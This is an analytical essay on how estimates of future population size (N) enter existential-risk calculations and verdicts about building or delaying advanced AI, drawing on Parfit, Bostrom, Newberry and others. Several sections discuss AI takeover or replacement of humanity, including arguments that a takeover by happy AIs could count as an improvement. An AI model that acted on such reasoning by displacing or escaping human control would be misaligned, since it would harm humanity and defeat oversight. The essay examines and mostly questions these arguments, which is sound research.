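# How many future lives are at stake in existential risk, and what that number does to verdicts on AI

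## What the future-population multiplier is and where it came from

The future-population multiplier, or N, is the number of lives, not counting those of people now alive, that a calculation treats as lost if humanity goes extinct. Philosophers use it to compare the value of preventing extinction with the value of helping people today. It matters for artificial intelligence because advanced AI might cause human extinction and might also help prevent it, and weighing these possibilities against each other may require a judgment of how bad extinction would be. Published figures for N range from under 30 billion to 10^58, a difference of more than 47 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

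### The formula

Calculations that use N mostly take this form:

value of a risk reduction = change in probability × (people now alive + N) × value per life

The change in probability is the absolute difference that an action makes to the chance of extinction. If a programme halves a risk from one in a million to one in two million, the formula uses the difference, which is one in two million. About eight billion people are alive now. They belong in the sum whatever one thinks about future generations, since extinction in the near future would kill them.

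Multiplying a probability by a number of lives gives an expected value, which is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, explain it with a lottery ticket. A ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300 has an expected value of £3, although its holder will receive either £300 or nothing. Similarly, an action that lowers the chance of losing a million people by 0.1 percentage points saves a thousand lives in expectation, although it will almost certainly make no difference to the outcome.

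Calculations usually set the value per life to one, so that the answer comes out in lives. This builds in two assumptions. The first is that future lives will be worth living. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) assumes that people on average have lives of significantly positive welfare. If future lives were bad on average, a large N would count against survival. The second assumption is that a life that never begins is as great a loss as the death of someone who already exists. Many people deny this, for reasons discussed below.

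N also applies only to some disasters. If a catastrophe kills billions of people but civilisation probably recovers, later generations still get to live, and the loss is roughly the number of dead. Extinction also prevents those later generations from existing. Existential catastrophes include extinction and any other permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential, such as a global tyranny that never ends.

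This last distinction is hard to capture in a formula based only on the number of lives. Greaves and MacAskill describe futures in which a superintelligent AI system takes power from humanity and settles the stars with an enormous workforce, perhaps made up almost entirely of AIs whose welfare would count morally. Such a future might hold as many beings as a good one and still be bad. In their own AI example, Greaves and colleagues avoid the difficulty by stipulating a catastrophe that leaves humanity's future nearly worthless, which lets them treat it like an extinction and use the same N. Someone who thinks an AI-run future might be worth half as much as a human one would have to apply only half of N.

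### From nuclear war to a number

The argument took its modern form in the nuclear debates of the early 1980s. In *Foreign Affairs*, the astronomer Carl Sagan (1983) described findings that smoke and dust from burning cities could cause months of extreme cold and darkness, now known as nuclear winter, and that human extinction could not be ruled out. Some people had argued that this raised the stakes by only one order of magnitude, from several hundred million deaths to several billion. Sagan replied that this count left out everyone who would never be born. He assumed a constant population, lifespans of about 100 years, and ten million years of human survival, which he took as typical for a successful species. On those assumptions, some 500 trillion people are still to come. (This implies a world population of five billion, replaced 100,000 times.) By that measure, extinction is a million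 times worse than a war that kills hundreds of millions.

Sagan offered the figure to readers who insisted on a number. He also listed losses that a count of people doesn't include, such as culture, science and the planet's evolutionary history.

A year later the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) closed his book *Reasons and Persons* with a comparison that most later writers start from. He asked readers to consider peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Most people, he wrote, think the bigger difference is between peace and the 99% war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so killing the last 1% of people might cut off nearly all of civilised history.

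Parfit gave no value for N, but the formula shows how large it must be for his ordering to hold. Take today's eight billion people, and suppose that the survivors of the 99% war would rebuild. Moving from peace to that war kills 7.92 billion people. Moving from that war to extinction adds the loss of the remaining 80 million lives plus N. The second loss is larger if N exceeds about 7.84 billion, which is less than today's population. An N of 30 billion is nearly four times that threshold. So a reader can accept Parfit's ordering without accepting an astronomical N, though "very much greater" would require more than 30 billion.

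Parfit thought that two different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians would say that extinction destroys a vast sum of possible happiness. Others care little about that sum and a great deal about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world, whose highest achievements would probably lie in future centuries. The size of N matters far less to the second group's argument, because a thousand times as many people need not produce a thousand times as much science, and the best of it might come after relatively few of them had lived.

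The utilitarian reasoning depends on the total view, which holds that an outcome is better the more well-being it contains. Extra happy lives then add value, so N counts in full. Person-affecting views reject this and consider only how things go for people who exist or will exist anyway. Parfit discusses a version by the philosopher Jan Narveson, who held that making people happy is good for them, but that adding happy people is good for no one and morally neutral. On this view, if humanity dies out, the people who would have come later never exist and so are deprived of nothing. N is then zero, although the deaths of the eight billion people alive now still count.

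Parfit was uncomfortable with both positions. The total view implies what he named the Repugnant Conclusion, that an enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose members flourish. The simplest person-affecting principle implies that nothing is wrong with a policy that leaves people in the distant future badly off, as long as it is worse for nobody in particular. This can happen because policies often change which people are born. Parfit ended the book still looking for a theory that avoided both problems.

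In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom put a number on the possible future and multiplied it by a very small change in risk. His most conservative figure was 10^16 lives on Earth alone, from a billion people at a time over a billion years. He then asked what it would be worth to reduce the risk by one millionth of one percentage point. One percentage point is a probability of 0.01, and a millionth of that is 10^-8, or one in a hundred million. So:

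10^-8 × 10^16 = 10^8, or 100 million lives saved in expectation

The eight billion people now alive hardly register in that total. Now set N to zero, as a person-affecting view would have it, and leave everything else alone:

10^-8 × (8 × 10^9) = 80 lives saved in expectation

The action and the risk are the same in both lines, but the value differs by a factor of more than a million. Greaves and MacAskill apply the same tiny reduction in risk to other multipliers and get a million lives at N = 10^14 and ten quadrillion (10^16) at N = 10^24. Bostrom's version assumes that if humanity escapes this one danger, it will live out its billion years, but other dangers could prevent that.

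Greaves and colleagues cite a 2007 estimate that a $20 billion asteroid-deflection system would halve this century's risk of an extinction-level impact, from one in a million to one in two million. If there would be 10^14 future people, the system saves 50 million lives in expectation, at $400 each. If there would be none, it saves 4,000, at $5 million each. Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for around $4,000, as their benchmark for ordinary charity. The asteroid system's cost per life is therefore a tenth of that benchmark in the first case and more than a thousand times it in the second. The costs are equal at about ten trillion (10^13) future people, which is inside the published range and not at its edge.

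### The published figures

The lowest estimates come from projections of a shrinking population. *With a Whimper* (Spears and Geruso, 2023) argues that fertility rates now normal in much of the world would shrink the population faster and further than most people realise. *Depopulation and Longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a finding by Spears and colleagues (2024) that fewer than 30 billion more people will ever be born if the whole world reaches and keeps the present fertility rate of the United States. About 120 billion people have already been born, which on this path would be about four-fifths of everyone who ever lives.

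The highest figure comes from a passage in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which a LessWrong forum user reposted as *How big is the cosmic endowment*. It is a count of digital minds, meaning conscious beings that run on computers and have morally important interests, assuming that they spread through all the space a civilisation from Earth could reach. Many of the figures between the lowest and the highest come from *How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry, 2021), a technical report from the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford.

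| Source | Year | What the figure counts | Kind of figure | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spears and colleagues, via *Depopulation and Longtermism* | 2024 | Births still to come if world fertility settles at the present US rate | Scenario | under 3 × 10^10 |
| Newberry | 2021 | People on Earth, if humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species | Scenario | 10^14 |
| Greaves and colleagues | 2021 | People on Earth, given a 0.1% chance of lasting a billion years | Expected | at least 10^14 |
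| Sagan | 1983 | People on Earth over ten million years at a constant population | Scenario | 5 × 10^14 |
| Bostrom | 2013 | People whom the Earth could support while it stays habitable | Possible | 10^16 |
| Greaves and MacAskill | 2021 | All scenarios together, main estimate | Expected | at least 10^24 |
| Newberry | 2021 | Biological people throughout the Solar System | Scenario | 10^27 |
| Newberry | 2021 | All scenarios together | Expected | about 10^30 |
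| Bostrom, via Newberry | 2014 | Biological people throughout the reachable universe | Possible | at least 10^35 |
| Newberry | 2021 | Biological people throughout the Milky Way | Scenario | 10^35 to 10^36 |
| Newberry | 2021 | Digital minds throughout the reachable universe | Scenario | 10^54 |
| Bostrom, via *How big is the cosmic endowment* | 2014 | Digital minds throughout the reachable universe | Possible | at least 10^58 |

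(Newberry gives 10^35 for the Milky Way in his text and 10^36 in his table, hence the range.)

The dozen figures in the last column are of three kinds, so they shouldn't be read as competing estimates of one quantity. A "possible" figure is the number of lives the available resources would permit. A "scenario" figure is the number of people who would live if events took a particular course, for example if humanity settled the Solar System and then lasted for billions of years. An "expected" figure is the sum of the figures for each scenario, weighted by probability.

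The number of lives in a scenario can be much larger than the expected number, even within a single calculation. Greaves and colleagues imagine ten billion people in each century for a billion years, which makes 10^17 lives. They give that future a probability of 0.1%, so it contributes 10^14 lives to the expected total. Quoting 10^17 as N would overstate their estimate a thousandfold.

Only an expected figure can go straight into the formula. The formula includes the change in the chance of extinction but not the chance that a surviving humanity ever leaves the Earth or builds a digital mind, so N has to account for those chances. Newberry makes this criticism of Bostrom's 2014 figures, which are for how many people could exist rather than the expected number. He adds that Bostrom meant them to be extremely conservative. The table supports this, since Newberry's scenario for a single galaxy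 has at least as many biological people as Bostrom's minimum for the entire reachable universe. A figure for how many people could exist is therefore not reliably an upper limit on the other figures.

Expected figures are scarcer, and in 2021 Newberry knew of no earlier serious attempt to produce one. These figures also depend heavily on probabilities for which there is little evidence. Greaves and MacAskill take their scenarios from Newberry, but their main estimate, 10^24, is a million times lower than his, partly because they offer it only as a minimum for any reasonable estimate. They also worry that an argument based on this number alone would depend on tiny credences in highly speculative scenarios, so they repeat their calculations with 10^18 and with 10^14. The 10^14 estimate excludes space settlement and digital minds.

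A net-risk verdict on AI is a judgement about whether building or speeding up advanced AI does more good than harm, counting both the risks it adds and the risks it removes. Reaching that verdict requires choosing a value of N only if the verdict changes somewhere between N = 30 billion and N = 10^58. If it does change, it matters whether any value of N deserves to be trusted.

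## When the multiplier cancels out of an AI risk comparison and when it decides it

N made such a difference to the asteroid-deflection system because it multiplied only the benefit. The system costs a fixed number of dollars, however many people might live later. With advanced AI, the worst possible harm and one of the largest possible benefits are both changes in the chance of extinction. N multiplies both, so it doesn't change which is larger.

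It is therefore worth writing out both options in full before looking for a value of N. (The algebra in this section is the author's own simplification, although several of the inputs come from published work.)

### Building AI or never building it

Take a stark choice between building advanced AI now and never building it. The comparison needs four quantities:

- p is the probability that AI causes human extinction.
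- Q is the probability of extinction from other causes, such as engineered pandemics, that AI would remove.
- N_A is the number of future lives if people build AI and humanity survives.
- N_0 is the number of future lives if people never build AI and humanity survives.

Building AI gives more future lives in expectation if

(1 − p) × N_A > (1 − Q) × N_0

Extinction risks that AI neither adds nor removes shrink both sides in the same proportion, so they drop out.

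If the future would be equally large either way, N_A equals N_0, and N drops out too. Building AI is then better if p is smaller than Q. Suppose p is 5% and Q is 10%. Building AI saves 5% of the future, which is 1.5 billion lives if N is 30 billion and 5 × 10^56 lives if N is 10^58. The recommendation is the same for both values of N. Someone who holds a person-affecting view and sets N to zero also gets this recommendation if the only thing at issue is whether the people now alive survive.

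McAleese (2022) similarly argues in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delaying superintelligent AI tends to lower total existential risk if the risk from AI is high relative to the sum of the other risks, and tends to raise it otherwise. Applying this test doesn't require an estimate of how many future lives are at stake.

Q is easy to overstate because it covers only the risk that AI would remove. If other dangers carry a 20% chance of extinction and AI would halve it, Q is 10%. A disaster that strikes before AI can help doesn't count towards Q, and a danger that AI makes worse, for example by helping terrorists design a pathogen, belongs in p. A high Q also depends on the idea that people can leave their other problems to an aligned superintelligence, meaning one that reliably does what they intend. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) presents that idea as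 a sceptic's reply to its own case for preparing early, then questions it.

The assumption that N_A equals N_0 is also open to doubt. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) frames the decision as a comparison of total welfare with and without transformative AI, whose main promise is much faster economic growth. If AI would also make the future larger, the break-even value of p is

p = 1 − (1 − Q) × N_0 / N_A

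Suppose that AI makes the future ten times larger and that Q is still 10%. The break-even p is then 91%, so the calculation favours building AI even if it is ten times as likely to kill everyone as to leave humanity alive. Nearly all of that tolerance for risk comes from the factor of ten, since the break-even p is only 10% when the two futures are the same size. If AI doubles the size of the future, the break-even p is 55%. If AI shrinks the future by more than a tenth, building it is a mistake even if p is zero.

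Only the ratio between the sizes of the two futures matters here. Going from 10^14 lives to 10^15 changes the verdict as much as going from 10^30 to 10^31. The 91% therefore depends on the assumption that humanity needs advanced AI to reach the larger future. If people could settle space without it, but more slowly, then N_0 is close to N_A and the break-even p falls back towards 10%.

The people now alive make a difference only when N is very small. Adding all 8.3 billion to both sides lowers the break-even p from 91% to about 89% if N_0 is 30 billion. If N is zero in both futures, the break-even p is 10% again, before counting any other benefits that AI might bring to the living. The verdict in this case therefore depends heavily on whether future people count, but hardly at all on which of the published figures is right.

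### How much a year of delay has to achieve

Most proposals for restraint call for delay. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would postpone superintelligence until adequate safeguards exist, which could take decades. It also reports that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. A delay can lower that risk, but each year of waiting also has drawbacks.

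Let P be the number of people now alive. If a year's delay cuts the risk from AI by some amount, the expected gain is that amount multiplied by P + N. The costs are:

- q × (P + N), where q is the other extinction risk in that year that AI would have removed;
- D, the number of deaths in that year that AI would have prevented;
- c × N, where c is the share of the future that humanity loses by reaching it a year later.

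Dividing everything by P + N shows that the delay pays if

cut in AI risk > q + (D + cN) / (P + N)

The least familiar of these quantities is c. A value for it follows from a claim in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which starts from what looks like an argument for haste. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has roughly 10^13 stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling the supercluster forfeits more than ten trillion potential lives. Bringing settlement forward by one second would then seem to do more good than almost any charity.

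But extinction would lose all of those seconds. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays people can realistically cause last for years or decades. Bostrom concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. If the galaxies stay usable for a billion years, one percentage point of their value is ten million years' worth. A one-year delay then loses about a billionth of the total, so c is about 10^-9. Because he wrote "over" ten million years, this is strictly an upper limit on c.

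N cancels out of this exchange rate too. Twice as many stars would double the cost of a year's delay and double the cost of extinction. That is why Bostrom could say that the exact numbers didn't matter as long as they were huge. (His phrase "astronomical waste" referred to the cost of delay, although later writers often use it for the loss from extinction, as the reference entry *Astronomical waste* points out.)

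*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), which considers only existing people, puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day. That is about 62 million a year, which can serve as a value for D. Using the whole figure assumes that AI would have prevented every one of those deaths, so it gives the highest estimate of lives lost to delay that the death toll allows. The table sets P to 8.3 billion and c to 10^-9. The middle column sets q to zero, and the last column spreads a 10% extinction risk evenly over a century, which makes q about 0.1% a year.

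| Future lives (N) | Cut in AI risk that a year's delay must achieve, if q = 0 | The same, if q = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75% | 0.85% |
| 3 × 10^10 | 0.16% | 0.26% |
| 10^11 | 0.057% | 0.16% |
| 10^14 | 6 × 10^-7 | 0.10% |
| 10^16 | 7 × 10^-9 | 0.10% |
| 10^24 or more | 10^-9 | 0.10% |

In the middle column, N matters more than anything else. The 62 million people who die are 0.75% of everyone alive, but a negligible share of everyone who might ever live. The threshold, which is the smallest cut in risk that makes up for their deaths, therefore falls as N grows. It stops falling once N is well above 6 × 10^16, because the loss from starting late is then much larger than the 62 million deaths and grows in proportion to N.

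The floor of 10^-9 applies to a future of about a billion years. If humanity's future lasted only a million years, and a year's delay lost one of them, c would be a millionth and the threshold would level off a thousand times higher. Even then, a year's delay would need to lower AI risk by only one part in a million.

Suppose that the risk from AI is 10% and that a thirty-year delay would halve it, a reduction of five percentage points. If N and q are both zero, the delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk by more than 22 points, which is impossible when the whole risk is only 10%. If q is zero and N is above about 29 billion, which is close to the lowest published estimate, the delay is worthwhile. The larger estimates all lead to the same verdict, so anyone who accepts one of them doesn't need a more accurate estimate.

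In the last column, with q at 0.1%, raising N from zero to 10^58 changes the threshold by a factor of about eight, compared with several million in the middle column. The thirty-year delay is still worthwhile if N is above about 85 billion. But if q is 0.2%, waiting thirty years adds six percentage points of other extinction risk to remove five from AI, so the delay is not worthwhile at any value of N. When N is large, the comparison is again between one risk and another. Someone with limited time for this calculation would learn more by refining the estimate of q than by deciding whether N is 10^24 or 10^30.

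If delaying AI raises the risk from it, the delay fails the test for any number of future people, and a larger N only increases the expected loss. McAleese mentions that the risk could rise because of war or a hardware overhang, a stock of unused computing power that could allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

For people who set N to zero, the threshold depends heavily on D. If AI would prevent only a tenth of each year's deaths, the threshold in the first row falls from 0.75% to 0.075%, and a thirty-year delay needs to lower the risk by only about two percentage points. Bostrom noted in 2003 that a person-affecting utilitarian would have to weigh the danger of dying in a catastrophe against the danger of dying of old age before the new medicine arrives. He thought it unwise to assign less than a 1% chance to breakthroughs that would let some living people benefit from the settlement of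 space. On his account, those people might gain vastly more than an ordinary lifespan, which would strengthen the case for speed. The formula here leaves out that gain because it counts each death as one lost life.

### Disasters that leave survivors

Advanced AI might also cause or prevent disasters that kill a great many people without ending humanity. Judging AI then requires weighing those disasters against extinction, and their relative weight depends on N for only part of its range.

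Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that the case that AI would cause severe disruption is much easier to make than the case that it would cause extinction. People live in many places and in different circumstances, so an argument that AI would cause extinction has to explain why every attempt to intervene, adapt or preserve a population would fail. An estimate of the chance of an AI disaster is therefore usually too high to use as p.

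A disaster could cause extinction without killing everyone, because a very small group of survivors may lack the genetic diversity to continue. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, gives a minimum viable population of 150 to 40,000 people. Even at the top of that range, a disaster would have to kill about 99.9995% of today's population to leave too few survivors. Recovery could also fail for other reasons, such as a ruined climate or the loss of essential knowledge.

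Suppose that a disaster kills a billion people and leaves a 1% chance that civilisation never recovers, in which case the whole of N is lost. The expected loss is a billion lives plus 1% of N. Extinction costs P + N. So extinction is worse by a factor of

(P + N) / (1 billion + 0.01 × N)

At N = 0 the factor is about 8, the ratio of the two death tolls. It rises to about 30 at N = 30 billion and 54 at N = 10^11. At N = 10^14 and above it stays at about 100. For N that large, the billion deaths are negligible and both losses are effectively proportional to N, so the factor is one divided by the 1% chance of no recovery.

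This can change a verdict on AI. Suppose a system would prevent a 20% chance of such a disaster but add a 1% chance of extinction. At N = 0, building it saves 200 million lives in expectation and loses 83 million, so building it looks right. At N = 10^14, it saves 0.2 trillion lives and loses one trillion, so building it looks wrong. The verdict changes at an N of about 15 billion, only about twice the present population.

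When N is above 10^14, the exchange rate depends almost entirely on the chance of no recovery. If that chance is one in a thousand, extinction is close to a thousand times worse than the disaster. If it is one in ten, extinction is at most ten times worse. Treating recovery as certain removes the ceiling, so the exchange rate would be 100,000 at N = 10^14 and would keep rising with N. A calculation that contrasts extinction with "merely" losing a billion people may depend on an unstated assumption that recovery is certain.

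On some moral views, the factor stays at about 8 no matter how large the possible future is. These include what Torres calls "equivalence views", which hold that extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved in going extinct. Torres holds such a view, with some qualifications, and still considers an extinction-level catastrophe the worst kind possible because it would have the highest possible death toll.

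### When AI takes humanity's place

In the formulas so far, an AI takeover counts as a total loss of N, even though the AI's own civilisation might have some value.

Let w be the value of a future run by AI successors, as a fraction of the value of a human future. If w is 0, the successors' lives count for nothing, perhaps because the machines feel nothing. If w is 1, their future is as good as the human one. A negative w means that their lives contain more suffering than happiness. Now let p be the chance that AI replaces humanity, and assume again that N_A equals N_0. Leaving aside the deaths of people now alive, building AI comes out ahead if

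p < Q / (1 − w)

N cancels again, but the tolerable risk depends heavily on w. If Q is 10%, the break-even p is 5% when w is −1, 10% when w is 0, and 20% when w is 0.5. When w is 0.9, the break-even p reaches 100%, so no chance of replacement is too high.

Someone unsure about w can use an average. If there is a 50% chance that the successors would be conscious, and a future full of conscious successors would be half as good as a human one, w is 0.25 and the break-even p is about 13%.

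Some published values of N already include beings like these. Torres points out that Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and that Greaves and MacAskill use "human" to cover any descendants of comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. Under these definitions, an AI could kill every member of our species without causing "human extinction" if it qualified as a descendant. Two people who want to prevent extinction may therefore mean different things by it.

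Anyone who counts 10^58 digital minds as humanity's future, but sets w to zero for the digital minds that an AI would create, needs a reason for treating the two so differently. For example, the AI might not be conscious, or might have no interest in creating happy minds. They need to state that reason because changing w from 0 to 0.9 raises the break-even p from 10% to 100%.

In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks accuses many people who work on advanced AI of being total utilitarians, or leaning that way, and argues that their theory gives no special weight to human lives. If AIs could get more happiness than people from the same resources, the theory would favour giving the resources to AIs. In the notation used here, w would be greater than 1, and the theory would count a takeover as an improvement. Hendrycks says that Bostrom's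 former institute sometimes distinguished "x-risk", a threat to all intelligent life from Earth, from "hx-risk", a threat to humans in particular. A future in which happy AIs replace humanity involves a great deal of hx-risk and very little x-risk.

The problem remains even if we count the deaths of everyone alive today. At w = 1, with N_A equal to N_0, the formula ranks certain human extinction above a 10% risk of losing everything if N is above about 75 billion. Most published figures for N are far higher.

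Hendrycks's evidence about actual people is weaker than his argument about the theory. He cites estimates by Andrew Critch, a researcher at UC Berkeley, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior, and that another 5% accept it because they expect AI to be fitter for survival. Hendrycks gives no method for either estimate. He also describes friendships, marriages and past affiliations that link staff at AI companies to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. None of this shows how much weight anyone gives to AI lives, and he concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse human extinction.

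A narrower claim has some independent support. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity and see this as the next step in evolution (testimony on openparliament.ca). He also listed more ordinary motives, such as making money and the belief that someone else will build the technology anyway. Hendrycks quotes the computer scientist Rich Sutton and others expressing similar views about replacement. But these people mostly appeal to intelligence or evolution rather than to the utilitarian reasoning that Hendrycks considers the greater danger.

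Hendrycks's more careful claim is about trade-offs. He describes a paper in which Bostrom and Carl Shulman discuss a compromise that gives 99.99% of resources to AIs with an exceptional capacity for well-being and 0.01% to humans. He takes this as a sign of where utilitarian priorities lie. On the same numbers, a utilitarian could apparently also secure humanity's survival with only one ten-thousandth of the available resources. Hendrycks replies that nobody can control the outcome so precisely, and that people may have to choose between guaranteeing human survival and keeping the chance of a much happier universe. If he is right, w has practical consequences.

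*Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* is a forum post that recommended Hendrycks's essay to effective altruists. One commenter replied that a utilitarian can want humans to survive and stay in control, because AIs might be incapable of well-being, might suffer, or might fail to create a flourishing future. Each is a reason for a low w. The commenter also objected that Hendrycks rejects impartiality because he dislikes its conclusions, arguing that slave owners would have disliked them too.

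Another reply is that wanting a universe of happy AIs gives no reason to build a superintelligence before people have solved alignment, because we have no reason to expect a misaligned system's goals to include anybody's happiness. I think this is the strongest reply, since it applies even to someone who is impartial between humans and machines. One commenter answered that a misaligned AI might wipe out humanity while pursuing its own well-being very effectively. That could happen, but a high w would then depend on the AI happening to have that goal.

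It is also possible to accept that AIs would matter morally and still oppose them as replacements. *Why I am not a successionist* bases its opposition on a preference for one's own kind, which its author compares to preferring family members to similar strangers. Hendrycks recommends a theory called Eigenism, which weights concern for others by how closely connected they are. Both approaches lower w. However, people living a million years from now would be very distant strangers as well, so a consistent weighting by closeness would probably also shrink N, and with it part of the case for worrying about extinction. Commenters on the forum post raised a different problem, which is that weighting people by connection might also justify favouring one's own sex or race. (One of them acknowledged that Hendrycks denies this in the case of race.)

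The choice of w also affects the case for delay. When N is very large, a year's delay must cut AI risk by (q + c) / (1 − w) to be worthwhile. If q is 0.1%, that is 0.1% at a w of zero, 0.2% at a w of 0.5 and 10% at a w of 0.99. As w rises, preventing a takeover preserves less value, while the other extinction risks remain just as bad. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that a long delay for the sake of alignment is clearly beneficial on only one of the three moral perspectives it considers, and not on total utilitarianism.

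At exactly w = 1, a large N favors speed, because the only loss from a takeover is then the eight billion people now alive, while a year's delay still loses a billionth of the future. Even with q = 0, a year's delay would have to cut AI risk by about 13 percentage points to be justified at N = 10^18, and no cut would be enough at N = 10^19. But this reversal requires w to be almost exactly 1, or higher. At w = 0.99 and q = 0, with a very large N, a cut of only one in ten million would justify the delay. A utilitarian who thinks AI successors would be even slightly worse than humans, and who sees little other risk in waiting, still has a strong reason to wait.

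## Estimating future lives if humanity stays on Earth

A future confined to Earth is the easiest to estimate, because it requires no guesses about settling other planets or building conscious computers. Newberry multiplies the number of centuries he expects humanity to last by the number of people he expects to live in each. Depending on which evidence he uses for duration, he gets between 10^13 and 10^16 lives. Researchers who assume that birth rates stay low get fewer than 30 billion. Most of that gap comes from the number of people per century. The duration estimates are also uncertain, since no other species has had our technology.

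### How long humanity might last

Humans have existed for at least 200,000 years, which would be very surprising if natural disasters were likely to wipe them out. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use this record to limit how high the annual risk of extinction from natural causes could be, assuming that it is the same every year. An annual risk of 1 in 14,000 would give humans about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving for 200,000 years, and a risk of 1 in 87,000 would give them a one-in-ten chance. They conclude that the annual risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000.

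At a constant annual risk of 1 in 87,000, a species lasts another 87,000 years on average. For humanity this is a minimum, because the true risk could be far lower given the same survival record. The minimum depends on who counts as human. If fossils from Morocco that are about 315,000 years old belong to our species, it rises to 137,000 years. Counting the whole genus *Homo*, which is about two million years old, raises it to 870,000 years.

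One objection is that only a species that has survived can do this calculation, so a long record might reflect luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this with several models of how long a species takes to develop science. In the simplest model, correcting for this luck always raises their upper limits on the risk by less than a factor of two. If the risk had been very high, the few species lucky enough to develop science would mostly have done so early, so their histories would be short. The correction becomes large only if science almost always takes close to 200,000 years. They find that implausible, partly because artwork and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

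These limits apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or diminished over human history, such as asteroids. They don't cover nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or advanced AI.

Fossils of other species suggest a longer future. One of the higher estimates for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, which implies an average lifespan of about 560,000 years. Another estimate implies 2.5 million. For hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, the median is about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. Newberry rounds the figures for both groups to a million years. (Sagan's 500 trillion lives assumed ten million, the top of Newberry's range for mammals.)

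Greaves and MacAskill also use a million years, although their introduction says that humanity would have a little over 200,000 years left if it lasted as long as a typical mammal species. The lower figure seems to subtract the time humans have already existed. If the annual risk of extinction is constant, that time shouldn't be subtracted, because a species that has lasted 200,000 years can expect as long a future as a new one.

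Most species are probably a poor comparison for one with technology. Gradual environmental change and competition with other species caused many past extinctions, and humans are unusually well protected against both because they live in almost every environment, eat a wide range of food and number in the billions. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 paper, adds that people can learn about a threat and respond to it. The lifespans of mammal species therefore probably understate how long humans could survive natural dangers, and they provide no evidence about dangers that humans create. The hominin figures are also problematic because our own ancestors probably drove some of those species to extinction.

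If humans can survive the things that usually drive individual species extinct, the frequency of mass extinctions may be a better guide to how long humanity will last. Five major ones have occurred in the past 541 million years, or about one every 100 million years. A broader count of 18 gives one every 30 million years. Newberry uses 100 million years for this case. This is a rough guide at best, because some humans might survive a mass extinction, and a smaller disaster might kill everyone. The worst volcanic eruption of the past two million years happened 74,000 years ago, and people in South Africa seem to have thrived before and after it.

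The longest duration is the time until the Earth becomes uninhabitable. Newberry puts this at about a billion years, as do Greaves and MacAskill. It is a limit on how long people could last here without altering the planet, and it doesn't make any shorter duration more likely. If the true date were twice as far away, the largest Earth-bound estimate would double, which is a small change given that the durations in use range from 87,000 years to a billion.

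Newberry settles on a million years and calls it conservative. He argues that human-made dangers could at worst reduce humanity's remaining time from a million years to almost none, whereas good protection could extend it by hundreds of millions of years. This reasoning is sound for an average, since a 10% chance of lasting 100 million years raises the expected duration to ten million, even if humanity otherwise dies out tomorrow. But the 10% has to be a judgment about future technology and politics, because no fossil evidence bears on it.

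### How many people will live in each century

One way to choose a population figure is to ask how many people the Earth could support. Published estimates of this carrying capacity start at two billion. Newberry reports that almost all of them exceed four billion and that some reach hundreds or thousands of billions, because better technology could feed and house more people. He uses the 11 billion people that the United Nations projected for 2100 in its 2019 report, rather than the high figures, and assumes that the population stays at 11 billion for as long as humanity lasts.

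With one set of people per century, his main estimate is:

10,000 centuries × 11 billion lives per century = 1.1 × 10^14 lives

This is the mammal row in his table, where he rounds 11 billion to 10^10. If people lived 75 years instead of 100, the same population would produce a third more lives. The table below shows his rounded figures for the other kinds of evidence. The last row applies the same method to the habitability limit, which he leaves out of his table.

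| Evidence for duration | Centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of our species | 10^3 | 10^10 | 10^13 |
| Hominin lifespans | 10^4 | 10^10 | 10^14 |
| Mammal lifespans | 10^4 | 10^10 | 10^14 |
| Frequency of mass extinctions | 10^6 | 10^10 | 10^16 |
| End of habitability | 10^7 | 10^10 | 10^17 |

The UN has since lowered its projection. Its 2024 report, which it still listed as its flagship edition in September 2026, projects that the population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall to 10.2 billion by 2100 (Dawn, *World population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2080s, United Nations says*, 2024). Using 10.2 billion instead of 11 billion lowers Newberry's total by 7%, but it still rounds to 10^14.

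The change in the shape of the curve matters more. Greaves and MacAskill described the 2019 projection as a plateau, which makes it fairly natural to assume that the population will stay at that level. Once a population has peaked and begun to fall, there is no obvious level to assume. The UN now puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from 30% a decade earlier, according to ThePrint's *Global peak, ageing population & low fertility rates*.

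The peak could also come sooner. Researchers at the American Enterprise Institute think world fertility probably fell below the replacement level in 2026 and the population could peak at about nine billion around 2056. RZN.info (2026), which takes these figures from an Axios story, also gives another forecast of 10.23 billion people in 2060. Forecasters therefore disagree by more than a billion people within the next 35 years, and Newberry's method has to extend one of these forecasts for a million years.

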